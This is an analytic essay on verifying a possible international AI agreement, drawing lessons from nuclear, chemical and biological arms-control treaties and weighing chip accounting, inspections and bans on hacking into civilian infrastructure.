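Cold War rivals inspected each other's missiles. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring radiation from the warheads. Under New START, which took effect in 2011, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 inspections a year and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites.

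*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no equivalent of these physical measurements, so inspectors cannot reliably tell what harm a system might do. This is a strong objection to limits on what models can do, but a weaker one to limits on training, because inspectors can count chips as objectively as missiles. But chips are much easier to hide, and there are more than 20 million frontier AI chips, compared with the 1,550 deployed warheads that New START allowed each country.

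Inspections can also stop. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, and Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023. Even so, the inspections gave both sides years of reliable information before relations broke down.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a closer precedent for AI hacking tools. A laboratory can use the same skills to make vaccines or weapons, just as a model can repair flaws or exploit them. The convention had no provision for routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret weapons programme under the cover of Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made medicines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

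The programme eventually employed perhaps 30,000 people. If each of them had had a 0.2 per cent chance of informing in a given year, the secret would almost certainly have come out in the first year. But the first senior insider to describe it to the West, Vladimir Pasechnik, did not defect until 1989, and Russia did not admit it until 1992. Many employees presumably knew only the cover story, or were too frightened to talk. This is good evidence that governments should not rely on whistleblowers alone.

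The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went much further. A member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever used this right. A government may be reluctant to accuse another of breaking the treaty before it has the proof that an inspection is meant to find.

Critics of an AI treaty tend to cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Washington Free Beacon notes that five countries had nuclear weapons when it was ratified and that four more have acquired them since. It credits American protection with persuading most allies not to build a bomb, and doubts that the United States could offer similar protection against hacking. That doubt is reasonable, because the country struggles to protect its own water companies.

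But the treaty's record is better than it looks from those numbers. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Of the four later nuclear states, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and Israel probably had its first weapon before the treaty took effect in 1970. Only North Korea joined and then built a bomb, and it announced its withdrawal before testing one.

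Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and let inspectors visit its declared nuclear sites throughout the 1980s, while secretly working on a bomb. Inspectors learned the scale of this work only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, and other countries then gave them wider powers. An AI agreement that covered only declared data centres could likewise miss work done at secret ones.

The nuclear treaty also offered help with nuclear power to countries that gave up the bomb. Belfield proposes a similar bargain, in which only countries that accept international safeguards could import the most advanced AI chips. This might attract many governments, but it conflicts with the policy of keeping those chips from China no matter what China promises. Washington would have to decide whether it valued inspections in China more than a larger lead.

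### Which checks would protect infrastructure?

Someone who mainly fears ever more capable models could reasonably accept an agreement based on chip accounting, inspections and some limits on research. For a few years at least, these measures would probably expose a very large secret project early enough to respond. They would do much less to prevent an attack on power stations, because China could obey every limit on training while adapting its existing models and keeping its hidden access to American utilities.

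Limits on training could still help indirectly by delaying models that can wreck equipment through a network. There is little evidence that today's AI can do this. But a version of Mythos Preview has already succeeded against a simulated control system, so the improvement needed may be small enough to make without a large training run.

A ban on pre-positioning in civilian infrastructure would address the fear more directly. Each country could check compliance by searching its own networks, without admitting foreign inspectors or revealing its hacking tools. The United States might refuse, though, because it would have to give up any pre-positioned access of its own.

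Defenders would have to find intruders much faster. If they have an even chance of finding an intruder within five years, their chance in any one month is about 1 per cent. To have an even chance within six months, they would need about 11 per cent a month. Sensors on the computers that run pumps and breakers would help, and utilities could install them whether or not China signed an agreement.

Even fast detection would not enforce such a ban in a war. A government that had decided to invade Taiwan would already expect hostility from the United States, so losing an agreement would hardly deter it. Finding the intruders before the war would still be valuable, because American utilities could remove them.
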